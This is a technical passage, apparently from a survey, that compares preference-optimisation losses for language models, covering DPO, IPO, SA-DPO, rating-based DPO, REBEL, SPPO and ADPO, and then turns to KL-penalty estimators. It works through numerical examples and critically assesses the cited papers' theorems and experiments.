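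Real datasets often have only one label per pair, so every pair looks like a 100% win. DPO then has no finite optimum for a pair taken alone. In practice, the margins stay finite because one set of parameters must fit all pairs and because developers stop training early. IPO's loss penalizes margins above its target, even when one response is much better. Hinge loss stops increasing the margin at 10, but that threshold is the same whether the majority is 55% or 95%.

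The choice of loss matters as much for developers who train a separate reward model. Tang and colleagues prove that minimising $f(\beta\rho)$ gives the same optimal policy as fitting a reward model with $f$ and then solving the KL-penalised objective exactly. The proof assumes that training reaches a global minimum, which it rarely does.

The table also simplifies SLiC. The original method applies the hinge loss to the policy's log-probabilities without subtracting the reference model's, and adds a cross-entropy term to keep the policy close to a reference model. If that term is averaged over responses sampled from the reference model, it equals the forward KL plus a constant.

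### Curvature and the reference term

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) study which of these choices affect the quality of the final policy. Their general formula replaces the reference model in the margin with an arbitrary base policy μ. DPO and IPO use the reference model as μ. SLiC, contrastive preference optimization (CPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO) set μ to 1, which removes the reference model from the margin.

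The theorem bounds the gap between the learned policy and a benchmark policy, which for DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences is the usual KL-penalised optimum. The bound depends on how well the dataset covers the relevant responses and on the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum.

When the loss has low curvature, a policy can be close to the minimum loss and still be far from the correct margin. Suppose DPO training at β = 0.1 ends with a loss 0.001 above the minimum for some pair. The margin is off by about 1 if the true win rate is 70%, but by about 4.5 if it is 99%, because the logistic loss is flatter there. Under squared loss, a given excess loss produces the same margin error at every win rate.

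Agarwal and colleagues tested these predictions in a small study on a standard summarisation benchmark. IPO's squared loss outperformed DPO's logistic loss, and they attribute the difference to curvature. Removing the reference model from the margin made the policy slightly but consistently worse.

The first finding is in some tension with the results of Tang and colleagues, who found little difference between losses on summarisation after tuning. Both studies are too narrow to show that squared loss is better in general. The curvature argument should apply most strongly to datasets with many lopsided preferences, where the logistic loss is flattest.

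The margin at the start of training explains the second finding. Suppose the preferred response is longer, and the reference model's log-probability for it is 20 lower than for the rejected one. Training then starts from a margin of 0 with the reference term and −20 without it. Starting from −20, the loss pushes hard to close a gap that has nothing to do with quality. SimPO reduces this problem by dividing each log-probability by the response's length. Removing the reference term did only slight harm in the study, which suggests that other limits on training, such as early stopping, can partly replace it.

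### More general families

DPO combines the KL penalty, the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose, and the log loss for fitting their choices. *DPO Unchained* generalises all three.

- The penalty can be any Bregman divergence. The argument for this comes from repeated training. The reference model in one round is the result of the previous round, so it should be the best starting point whatever rewards come next. Formally, the loss behind the penalty has to be proper.
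- The choice model can be any increasing function $F$ of the difference in value between two responses, provided that $F(z) + F(-z) \le 1$. Any shortfall from 1 is the probability that the labeller declines to choose. A labeller might prefer the first response 50% of the time, prefer the second 30% of the time, and abstain otherwise.
- The final loss can be any function that strictly decreases as the margin grows. It need not be convex, and it can go with any of these choice models.

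The third result, the paper's main theorem, excludes IPO, whose loss rises again beyond the target margin. The paper's own version of squared loss is flat beyond the target, so it doesn't push an overly large margin back down. The theory therefore omits IPO's main protection against excessive margin growth, which is the reason many developers would choose IPO.

The theorem shows only that a strictly proper loss exists for each combination. Such a loss has two parts, one for each outcome of a comparison, but training uses only one part for both outcomes. Unless the two parts are mirror images, as in DPO, training need not recover the true win rate. For example, with the exponential loss and the sigmoid as the choice model, the best value of βρ for a pair that labellers split 70 to 30 is 0.42, which the sigmoid turns into a predicted win rate of 60%.

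*DPO Unchained* reports a deliberately small experiment that trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with a non-convex loss. This loss behaves like the exponential loss for correctly ordered pairs but levels off for badly misordered ones. Models trained with three settings of the loss won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons against a model trained with the ordinary exponential loss, averaged over two runs. Non-convex losses can evidently work, but these results don't establish an advantage.

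Kim and colleagues' Bregman preference optimization has the same optimal policy as DPO, so every loss in the family has an optimal margin of 8.5 in the 70% example. But in GPO, changing the loss usually changes the optimum.

The preference ratio $R_{\text{data}}$ that the policy's $R_\theta = e^{-\beta\rho}$ has to match is unknown, because the data contain only individual labels. Kim and colleagues prove that for any suitable convex function φ, developers can minimise the average over labelled pairs of

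$$\phi'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta - \phi(R_\theta) - \phi'(1/R_\theta).$$

This loss differs from the Bregman divergence between the two ratios only by a constant, so it has the same minimizer. For a single pair, φ affects the size of the gradient but not its direction.

The differences in size can be very large. The table shows how strongly three losses in the family push up βρ for a pair with a single label.

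| Convex function φ(R) | Loss, with $u=\beta\rho$ | Push at u = 0 | Push at u = 2 | Push at u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's function | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| $R\log R - R$ | $e^{-u} - u$ | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| $(R-1)^2$ | $e^{-2u} - 2e^{u}$ | 4 | 14.8 | 297 |

The second loss has a constant gradient with respect to the margin by which the policy separates a pair, and the third has a gradient that grows in magnitude as the margin widens. Neither loss is bounded below when a pair has only one label. The proof that the losses share an optimum relies on opposing labels for the same pair to balance these gradients, and a small dataset may not contain such labels.

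The scaled Basu's power divergence, which did best of the family in Kim and colleagues' experiments, also has a parameter λ that sets how the gradient changes with the margin. When λ is between −1 and 0, the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. At λ = −½, the loss is the exponential loss applied to half of βρ. This halving also corrects the predicted win rate in the previous example to 70%.

### Does a low loss guarantee a correct ranking?

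All of these losses are proxies for the simpler aim of ranking each pair correctly. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that getting close to the best achievable loss does not guarantee a low ranking error.

Their proof uses a pair of near-synonymous responses to which every available model gives nearly equal scores. If the largest possible score difference is 0.01, a model that scores both responses equally has a logistic loss of 0.693, and the best available model has a loss of 0.688. The losses are almost equal, but only the second model counts as ranking the responses correctly. Shrinking the largest possible score difference makes the losses as close as we like.

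The abstract's stronger claim, that a loss of zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, is false for the logistic loss. Every misranked pair has a loss of at least log 2, so an average loss of 0.07 means that at most about 10% of pairs are misranked. The concern is more serious when labellers disagree, because then the average loss can't get near zero. If they split 70 to 30 on every pair, the lowest possible average loss is 0.61, at which this argument rules out only error rates above 88%.

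The theorem also assumes that no model can separate the difficult pair by much. Elsewhere, however, the paper assumes that language models can scale up their scores without limit, which would allow any correct ranking to have any margin. Mohri and Zhong also prove that DPO gives the correct ranking on a finite dataset if the labels are consistent, the model can separate every pair, and the loss approaches zero. The negative result therefore applies best to models with limited freedom to change, such as those trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Errors in ranking near-synonyms may also do little harm in practice.

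Their remedy is to require a minimum margin by subtracting a constant γ from the score difference inside the loss. SimPO already does this with one constant for all pairs. The structure-aware version, SA-DPO, makes the required margin proportional to a distance $d$ between the two responses:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho - \tau\,d(y_w,y_l)\big).$$

The distance between two responses can be computed from their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) or from the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. The loss then requires a large margin between very different responses and almost none between responses that mean nearly the same thing.

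The required margin makes the policy more confident than the labels justify. When 70% of labellers prefer one response and β = 0.1, subtracting 0.5 raises the optimal margin from 8.5 to 10.9. Ordinary DPO would reach 10.9 only if about 75% of labellers preferred that response.

In experiments with Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, SA-DPO ranked more test pairs correctly than the alternatives, averaged over five runs.

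| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

SA-DPO's gains over DPO were about 2 percentage points with Qwen2.5-7B on another dataset. A separate ranking model ranked SA-DPO's responses above DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons. The improvements are modest and clearest on ambiguous pairs.

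The paper's experiment on 100 pairs of near-synonyms is harder to interpret. DPO stopped at a loss of 0.17, while SA-DPO reached 0.003. The paper attributes the gap to SA-DPO's smaller required margin, but ordinary DPO requires no margin, and the two losses are nearly identical when the distance is close to zero. SA-DPO also ended with the larger score difference, 6.3 against 1.7, which is odd for a method meant to avoid creating false differences between synonyms.

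The paper also recommends losses that rise more steeply when a pair falls short of its margin. Suppose a model can't separate responses by more than 1, but the loss requires a margin of 2. The guarantee allows an error rate of up to 62% with the logistic loss (at β = 1), 44% with a squared hinge and 30% with a cubic hinge. As the required margin grows, all three limits approach 100%, although the paper describes the limit for the cubic hinge as falling towards zero.

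On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a required margin of 1, DPO reached a final ranking accuracy of 71.6%, IPO 94.5% and the cubic hinge 99.7%. People disagree about such comparisons too often for 99.7% to reflect better judgement, so it probably reflects how closely the model fitted its training labels. Steep losses also magnify labelling mistakes. For a mislabelled pair with a score difference of −5, the cubic hinge has a gradient of 108, while the logistic loss has a gradient just under 1.

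### Adding ratings to the labels

A comparison doesn't show whether the winner was slightly better or much better. Some datasets also have a rating for each response, often from another language model. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use the rating gap $g$, the preferred response's rating minus the rejected one's, in three losses:

- Ratings DPO (RDPO) adds the ratings to the reward, which gives $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho - \tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}g\big)$. A smaller $\beta_1$ places more trust in the ratings.
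- Ratings IPO (RIPO) makes the same change to squared loss, giving $\big(\beta\rho - \tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}g - \tfrac12\big)^2$.
- Maximum-likelihood RDPO (ML-RDPO) treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the reward gap. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho) + (g-\beta\rho)^2/(2V)$, where $V$ is the variance of the noise.

With β = 0.1, $\beta_1$ = 1 and a response that labellers prefer 70% of the time and whose rating is 2 points higher, RDPO raises the optimal margin from 8.5 to 10.5, and RIPO raises it from 2 to 4. If the response always wins, RDPO's optimal margin is still infinite. ML-RDPO's is about 21 when $V$ is 1, because its squared term stops the margin from growing much beyond the value implied by the ratings. Unlike RDPO and RIPO, ML-RDPO can also combine comparisons and ratings collected on different prompts.

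The theoretical case for ratings rests on the flatness of the logistic loss. The known error bound for DPO contains the factor $R_{\max}^2 e^{4R_{\max}}/N$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $N$ is the number of pairs. If the largest reward rises from 1 to 2, the exponential term alone increases the number of pairs needed to keep the same bound by a factor of about 55. Viano and colleagues prove that RDPO and ML-RDPO avoid this exponential dependence when the ratings are accurate, and that the guarantee still holds with some error in the ratings. These are upper bounds, so they don't show that DPO needs that much data.

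In experiments with Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting model on two instruction-following benchmarks, and ML-RDPO came second. Both beat DPO, IPO, SimPO and a method that uses only ratings. RDPO's results also varied least between models. Viano and colleagues tuned the weight on the ratings using Zephyr and reused it for the other two models, so the method seems fairly easy to transfer. RIPO, which uses a squared loss, did less well.

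### Fixed datasets and new labels

The guarantees and experiments above mostly concern offline training, where the preference pairs are fixed before training begins. Agarwal and colleagues note that offline methods can't in general reach the best policy available to online RLHF, which samples from the policy as it trains. Collecting new labels in each round changes several of the conclusions.

A loss computed on a fixed dataset constrains the policy only on the responses in that dataset. Suppose the log-ratio of a preferred response falls to −3 and that of the rejected response to −12. The margin is 9, so the DPO loss is low, but the policy now produces the preferred response 5% as often as the reference model does. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that no labeller has seen. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and Viano and colleagues list several reports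 of it. In iterated RLHF, those other responses appear in the next round's samples, where labellers can reject them.

New samples also improve coverage. The bound for DPO includes the average, under a policy, of the ratio between that policy's probability of a response and the response's probability in the data. A response that the policy produces 10% of the time but makes up only 0.1% of the data adds 10 to this average. If the data come from the current policy, the average is 1 at the start of the round and grows as the policy changes.

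The anchor to the reference model depends on where the responses come from. Expanding IPO's loss gives a term $\rho^2$, which penalises differences in log-ratio between the two responses in a pair. If both responses come from the reference model and the policy is still close to it, the average of $\rho^2$ is about four times the KL divergence. If the responses come from another source, the average can be very different from that. Tang and colleagues found that offline losses have difficulty enforcing the intended KL penalty for this reason. Labelling the current policy's responses applies the constraint to responses that the policy produces.

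When a reward model is trained with squared loss, its score for a response is that response's average win rate against the other responses in the data, up to scale and an added constant. Scores from different rounds of RLHF therefore aren't directly comparable. A response that beats 80% of the SFT model's outputs might beat only half of a later policy's outputs, so its score would fall even though its quality hadn't changed. The logistic loss avoids this if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, because it then recovers the same reward differences regardless of which responses are compared.

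As the policy improves, its two responses to a prompt may also become harder to tell apart, making more labels close to random. With enough labels, small margins would minimise the DPO and IPO losses on such pairs, while minimising hinge loss would still require a margin of 10. With one label per pair, all three losses treat the outcome as certain, so collecting several labels on close pairs could help more than changing the loss. Mohri and Zhong argue that their results still apply in iterated training because each round minimises the same kind of loss, but they leave how to choose new responses to future work.

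The optimal margin is relative to the current reference model. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer one response to another. If the developer replaces the reference model after each round, two rounds of DPO at β = 0.1 can move the log-probability ratio between the two responses by 17 instead of 8.5, even though the labellers' preferences haven't changed.

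## Fitting the policy to scored responses by regression

DPO and similar methods train only on which of two responses was preferred. When a reward model has scored both responses, the developer also knows the difference between their scores and can train the policy to reproduce it. The policy update is then a regression, usually with squared error, which the developer repeats each round on fresh samples.

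### Regressing on reward differences

Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of round $t$, and use it as the reference model for that round. As in the derivation of DPO, comparing two responses removes $Z$, so the KL-penalised optimum satisfies

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right] = r(y) - r(y').$$

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, train the policy to make the two sides equal. One round of their method goes as follows.

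1. The current policy $\pi_t$ produces a response to each prompt. A second response comes either from $\pi_t$ or from a fixed dataset.
2. A reward model scores both responses.
3. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.
4. The new policy becomes the reference model for the next round.

In the three-response example with β = 1, responses C and A have rewards 2 and 0, so the target difference between their log-ratios is 2. At the start of the round both log-ratios are 0, and the loss is $(0-2)^2 = 4$. If training then raises C's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers A's from 0.5 to 0.4, the log-ratios become 0.69 and −0.22. Their difference is 0.92, and the loss falls to 1.17. The loss reaches zero at the optimal policy, where C has probability 0.318 and A has 0.215. If the difference goes past 2, the loss rises again. IPO also has a finite target, but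 uses the same one for every pair.

In the second round, the target is still 2, now measured from the new policy. An exact fit gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.056, 0.331 and 0.612. After ten rounds, C's probability is 0.9998, the same as after one round with β at 0.1. The moving reference therefore limits the change in each round but not the total change. Dual-regularised advantage regression addresses this by keeping the starting model as a second reference.

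If the regression fits every response exactly, REBEL is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method, with step size measured by KL divergence. The average reward then never falls between rounds, and its gap from the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. Gao and colleagues call the exact fit a strong assumption. They also show that natural policy gradient, an older reinforcement learning method, approximately solves the same regression by taking one step of a standard least-squares algorithm.

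REBEL needs neither clipping nor the value network that PPO uses to estimate expected rewards. It outperformed PPO and DPO on a summarisation benchmark with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with REBEL reached a length-corrected win rate of 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

### Giving each response its own target

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward with a win rate. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent such a loop. The paper's method, SPPO, searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

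In each round the current policy produces several responses per prompt, and a preference model compares them. If $w(y)$ is a response's average win rate against the current policy, SPPO minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \frac{w(y) - \tfrac12}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

The reference is again the previous round's policy. With β = 1, a response that wins 80% of its comparisons has a target log-ratio of 0.3, so its probability should rise by 35%. The probability of a response that wins half its comparisons should stay the same.

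Unlike REBEL, SPPO sets a separate target for each response, which matters for likelihood displacement. In the earlier example, the preferred response had a log-ratio of −3 and the rejected one −12. With β at 0.1, β times the margin is 0.9. A squared-error loss with a target of 1 for this quantity would be only 0.01, even though the preferred response has become much less likely. When one response always wins, SPPO's targets are log-ratios of +5 and −5, and its loss on the pair is 1.13 after multiplying by β² to put it on the same scale.

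Wu and colleagues trained on 60,000 prompts with PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. SPPO reached length-corrected win rates of 28.5% with Mistral-7B and 38.8% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Models trained with repeated DPO or IPO tended to get worse on other benchmarks as they optimised PairRM's scores, while SPPO's gains were consistent. SPPO's Llama result is higher than REBEL's, but the training set-ups differed, so this doesn't show that SPPO's loss is better.

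Moonshot AI used a very similar update to train its Kimi k1.5 model in 2025. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, write it as

$$\tfrac12\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the current policy's responses to the prompt. The reference is the policy that generated the samples. That policy can lag behind the one in training, because long responses take time to generate and developers work in large batches.

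SPPO uses the same loss, apart from a factor of one half, with the win rate as the reward. A policy beats itself half the time on average, so the ½ that SPPO subtracts from the win rate is the policy's average reward. Xu and colleagues' analysis of the Kimi update therefore applies to SPPO too.

### What the average reward changes

The exact target for a response's log-ratio is $r(y)/\beta - \log Z$. Replacing $\beta\log Z$ with the average reward is accurate when β is large. Otherwise it makes every target too high. In the three-response example, with β at 1, the average reward is 0.6 and $\log Z$ is 0.84:

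| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Exact target log-ratio | −0.84 | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| Target using the average reward | −0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| New policy, exact targets | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 |
| New policy, average-reward targets | 0.252 | 0.486 | 0.261 |

The second set of targets would need probabilities that add up to 1.28, so the regression can't match them all exactly. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy it finds instead exactly maximises the reward minus the usual KL penalty and an additional chi-squared penalty. Chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_t$ and 1, so it grows quickly when a response becomes many times more likely. The weight of the chi-squared penalty adjusts automatically to the distribution of rewards.

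The effect can be large when few responses are good. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 10% of samples, correct answers have reward 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 0.1. In one round, the exact targets would raise the success rate to 99.96%, while the average-reward targets would raise it to about 75%.

The slower update also depends less on which answers happen to be sampled. With eight answers to a prompt, a developer might estimate the baseline for each from the other seven. If one of those seven is correct instead of none, the estimated exact target for a wrong answer falls from 0 to −8.1, while the average-reward target falls only to −1.4. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on mathematical reasoning, the average-reward method was more stable and performed better than GRPO, a common clipped method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The experiments didn't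 test human preferences, where a few unusually high scores may be mistakes.

### Where squared error is weak

The gradient of squared error is proportional to the error, so an outlying reward has a large influence. If the reward model gave response C a score of 20 by mistake, the initial gradient for the pair in the REBEL example would be ten times as large. To match the target, the policy would also have to multiply the odds of C against A by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. SPPO limits this problem because a win rate can't exceed 1. REBEL has no such protection when it uses raw reward-model scores.

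Responses that the sampling policy rarely produces have the opposite problem, because they contribute almost nothing to the average loss. If an excellent response appears once in 1,000 samples, it will be missing from more than 99% of groups of eight. The policy's log-ratio for it then depends on generalisation from other responses. For a policy that always gives that response, a standard bound on the error is the root-mean-square error under the sampling policy multiplied by $\sqrt{1000}$ (about 32). REBEL can reduce the problem by drawing the second response in each pair from a dataset of good answers, if the developer has one.

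Squared error also penalises a mistake about two useless responses as heavily as an equal mistake about two excellent ones. Selective links would change this. Squared error also ignores how much the responses differ in meaning. *S-SPPO* (2026) calls SPPO's preference margin uncalibrated for this reason, and adjusts it according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning. The adjustment resembles SA-DPO's variable margin, but applies to win rates.

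### Clipped squared loss and self-rewarding training

Clipping the squared loss looks like a simple remedy for outliers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a clipped version in its theory of models that supply their own rewards. The loss for a pair is its squared error if the predicted and target differences are both below a threshold $B$ in absolute value, and zero otherwise.

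This clipped loss is used only in the proof, where it keeps each pair's loss below $4B^2$. The proof uses that bound to get from the error on a sample to the error on all responses. The algorithm being analyzed trains the policy with REBEL's ordinary squared loss, and the paper reports no experiments. If the clipped loss were used for training, a pair whose predicted difference had drifted past the threshold would have no gradient to bring it back. A Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, would limit the influence of outliers while still giving them a gradient.

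The theory concerns an unusual reward, the log-probability that the current policy gives to its own response. The current policy generates both responses in each pair and also serves as the reference. The optimal updated policy is then proportional to $\pi_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}$. In the three-response example with β at 1, one round changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.595, 0.381 and 0.024. Response C, the best one, loses most of its probability because the policy rarely produced it.

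Fu and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite response a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}} + a^{T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad a = \big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-1/2}.$$

$\kappa_0$ is the average inverse of the probability that the initial model gives its most likely response. $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

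The bound doesn't support that conclusion. Since $c$ covers the initial model as well, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so the second term is never larger than the first, and removing the second term can at most halve the bound. The bound is also very loose for text of ordinary length. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.8 at each of 200 steps, $1/c$ is at least $2\times10^{19}$, and $n$ would have to be larger still. Finally, the result concerns confidence, and a model can become certain of a bad answer, as the example shows.

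### Cross-entropy in place of squared error

Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, proposes a different loss, Anchored Direct Preference Optimization. It takes a group of candidate responses and a target distribution $q$ over them, for instance the softmax of their rewards. It then turns the policy's log-ratios into a second distribution,

$$\tilde p(y) = \frac{(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} (\pi(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'))^{1/\tau}},$$

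and minimises the cross-entropy between them. This is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\tilde p)$, so ADPO is the softmax matching loss applied to log-ratios. An exact fit gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y)^\tau$.

With τ at 1 and $q$ proportional to $e^{r}$, the targets in the example are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The resulting policy is 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318, the same as with REBEL. This loss differs from REBEL's in its gradient with respect to each candidate's log-probability, which is $(\tilde p - q)/\tau$ and so can't exceed $1/\tau$ in size. If the reward model scores C at 20 instead of 2, the initial gradient for C only doubles in size, from 0.33 to 0.67.

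The cross-entropy loss limits how much an outlier can affect each update, but it doesn't change where the policy ends up. With a score of 20, the optimal policy would still produce C almost every time. Wang describes the curvature of the loss as an implicit trust region, a limit on how far the policy moves. But the region is centred on the target, so it doesn't keep the policy near its anchor when the target is far away.

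### ADPO's experiments

Wang's main experiments test ADPO on synthetic choice problems in which a small network ranks four candidates, each represented by a list of numbers. None of the experiments use a language model. The networks have 8,000 to 260,000 parameters, and another network defines the true rewards. Wang added four kinds of noise at three levels and averaged the results over ten runs. The measure, WinMass, is the probability of the best candidate under $\tilde p$, and random guessing scores 0.25.

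| Noise | Level | No anchor, soft labels | No anchor, hard labels | ADPO pairs, soft | ADPO pairs, hard | ADPO groups, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with outliers | Light | 0.531 | 0.636 | 0.777 | 0.762 | 0.818 |
| | Medium | 0.493 | 0.444 | 0.746 | 0.700 | 0.764 |
| | Heavy | 0.375 | 0.418 | 0.725 | 0.675 | 0.734 |
| Distribution shift | Light | 0.653 | 0.717 | 0.752 | 0.738 | 0.790 |
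| | Medium | 0.677 | 0.711 | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.826 |
| | Heavy | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.769 | 0.755 | 0.733 |
| Flipped labels | Light | 0.673 | 0.707 | 0.775 | 0.734 | 0.780 |
| | Medium | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.730 | 0.744 | 0.800 |
| | Heavy | 0.542 | 0.559 | 0.714 | 0.702 | 0.743 |
| Cauchy (frequent extreme errors) | Light | 0.579 | 0.671 | 0.740 | 0.756 | 0.793 |
| | Medium | 0.523 | 0.543 | 0.735 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
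| | Heavy | 0.513 | 0.508 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.735 |

Hard labels record only the winner, and soft labels give a probability of winning. ADPO on pairs with hard labels is ordinary DPO with β equal to $1/\tau$. Wang instead uses "standard DPO" for the two columns without an anchor, although DPO has a reference model, and reports improvements of 12% to 93% over them. Compared with ordinary DPO, training on whole groups improves WinMass by 3% to 9% in eleven of the twelve settings and lowers it by 3% in the other. This is a fairer estimate of what ADPO adds to DPO, though it is slightly high because the table shows the better of two group versions.

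The anchor also had an advantage because Wang trained it for 30 steps on clean data, which the methods without an anchor were not trained on. With a random anchor, the reported gains were only 8% to 15%. Under medium Gaussian noise, larger networks seemed to benefit more from anchoring. ADPO on pairs scored 0.516, 0.716 and 0.718 at the three sizes, while the method without an anchor stayed between 0.416 and 0.440.

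Wang then compared a fixed anchor with one reset to the current policy every five epochs (passes through the data), over 80 epochs in total. Both versions trained on whole groups.

| Noise | Fixed anchor | Moving anchor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with outliers | 0.702 | 0.780 | +11.1% |
| Distribution shift | 0.706 | 0.698 | −1.1% |
| Flipped labels | 0.740 | 0.785 | +6.1% |
| Cauchy | 0.709 | 0.759 | +7.0% |

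The moving anchor did better in three of the four settings. Wang attributes this to the anchor adapting as the policy learns to filter out noise. A simpler possibility is that each reset lets the policy apply the same target again, so the moving anchor is also a weaker penalty. Wang didn't vary the penalty strength to separate the two explanations. WinMass also measures the policy relative to an anchor, which makes scores under different anchors hard to compare. The anchored version scored higher than the version with no anchor in every setting, by 51% with Gaussian noise, 24% with Cauchy noise, 10% with flipped labels and 3.5% under distribution shift.

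The last experiment trained small "student" networks to imitate larger "teacher" networks that control simulated robots. Each student learned from 10,000 states, each with eight possible actions ranked by the teacher's estimates of their value. The fixed anchor was the student's random starting point, and the moving anchor was a running average of its past policies. The baseline was ordinary distillation, which copies the teacher's probabilities.

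| Method | HalfCheetah return | KL from teacher | Hopper return | KL from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8,476.5 | – | 1,169.8 | – |
| Distillation | −309.0 | 30.50 | 36.9 | 16.98 |
| ADPO, fixed anchor | 279.3 | 10.45 | 177.3 | 7.61 |
| ADPO, moving anchor | 166.8 | 0.62 | 855.6 | 3.97 |

Wang recommends fixed anchors for learning from a teacher, but these results hardly support that. The fixed anchor had the higher return on HalfCheetah, but it was only 3% of the teacher's. The moving anchor reached 73% of the teacher's return on Hopper and ended closer to the teacher on both tasks. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the moving anchor's returns varied widely.

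The argument about bounded gradients carries over to language models because it concerns the loss rather than the network. The anchor comparison is much weaker evidence, because a random starting point is very different from an SFT model and four fixed candidates can't show whether a policy drifts towards strange text that its reward model overrates. Wang also says that ADPO still needs testing on language models with human feedback.

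## Computing the KL penalty

The regression methods build the reference model into the target for each log-ratio. PPO and GRPO use a separate KL penalty, which the training code has to estimate. The choice of estimator and where the code applies it both affect training, and some combinations have no useful effect or push the policy in the wrong direction.

### Why the penalty is an estimate

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token responses. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so the code could compute the exact divergence one token at a time, but a 1,000-token response would require storing 100 million probabilities from each model. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) gives this memory requirement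 as the reason for estimating the penalty from samples.

Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, shows the usual code, which is short. The policy generates a response, and both the policy and the reference model compute the log-probabilities of its tokens. The code then subtracts the reference model's total from the policy's to get the log-ratio, here called $d$. The average of $d$ over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, but the value for a single response can be far from that average and can even be negative.

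Ziegler and colleagues used this estimate to adjust β toward a target KL, changing β by at most 2% per step. According to Lambert, developers have since returned to a small fixed β, or dropped the penalty in many recipes for training reasoning models.

### Three estimators

The common estimators are

$$k_1 = d, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 d^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-d} - 1 + d.$$

| Log-ratio $d$ | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
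|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0048 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.14 |
| −2 | −2 | 2 | 4.39 |

$k_3$ has the same average as $k_1$ because the term it adds, $e^{-d} - 1$, averages to zero under the policy. This follows because $e^{-d}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, and its average is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y) = 1$. The added term also offsets some of the variation in $d$. The average of $k_2$ only approximates the KL divergence, and works best when the two models are close.

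In the three-response example, the KL divergence of the optimal policy at β = 1 is 0.26. $k_1$ and $k_3$ average exactly that, and $k_2$ averages 0.29. The standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.72 for $k_1$, 0.29 for $k_2$ and 0.23 for $k_3$.

$k_3$ loses this advantage when the policy is much narrower than the reference model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, simulated this using normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.2 for the policy and 1 for the reference model. The true divergence was 1.13. In four runs of 10,000 samples, $k_1$ averaged 1.13 every time, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. $k_3$ averaged between 0.66 and 0.98, with standard deviations from 1.5 to 27. Its variance is infinite here because rare samples have enormous values of $e^{-d}$. A language model gives every token some probability, which keeps the variance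 finite, but it can still be very large.

### What each estimator does to the policy

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of a quantity can have a bad gradient. The product rule gives the gradient of the reverse KL as

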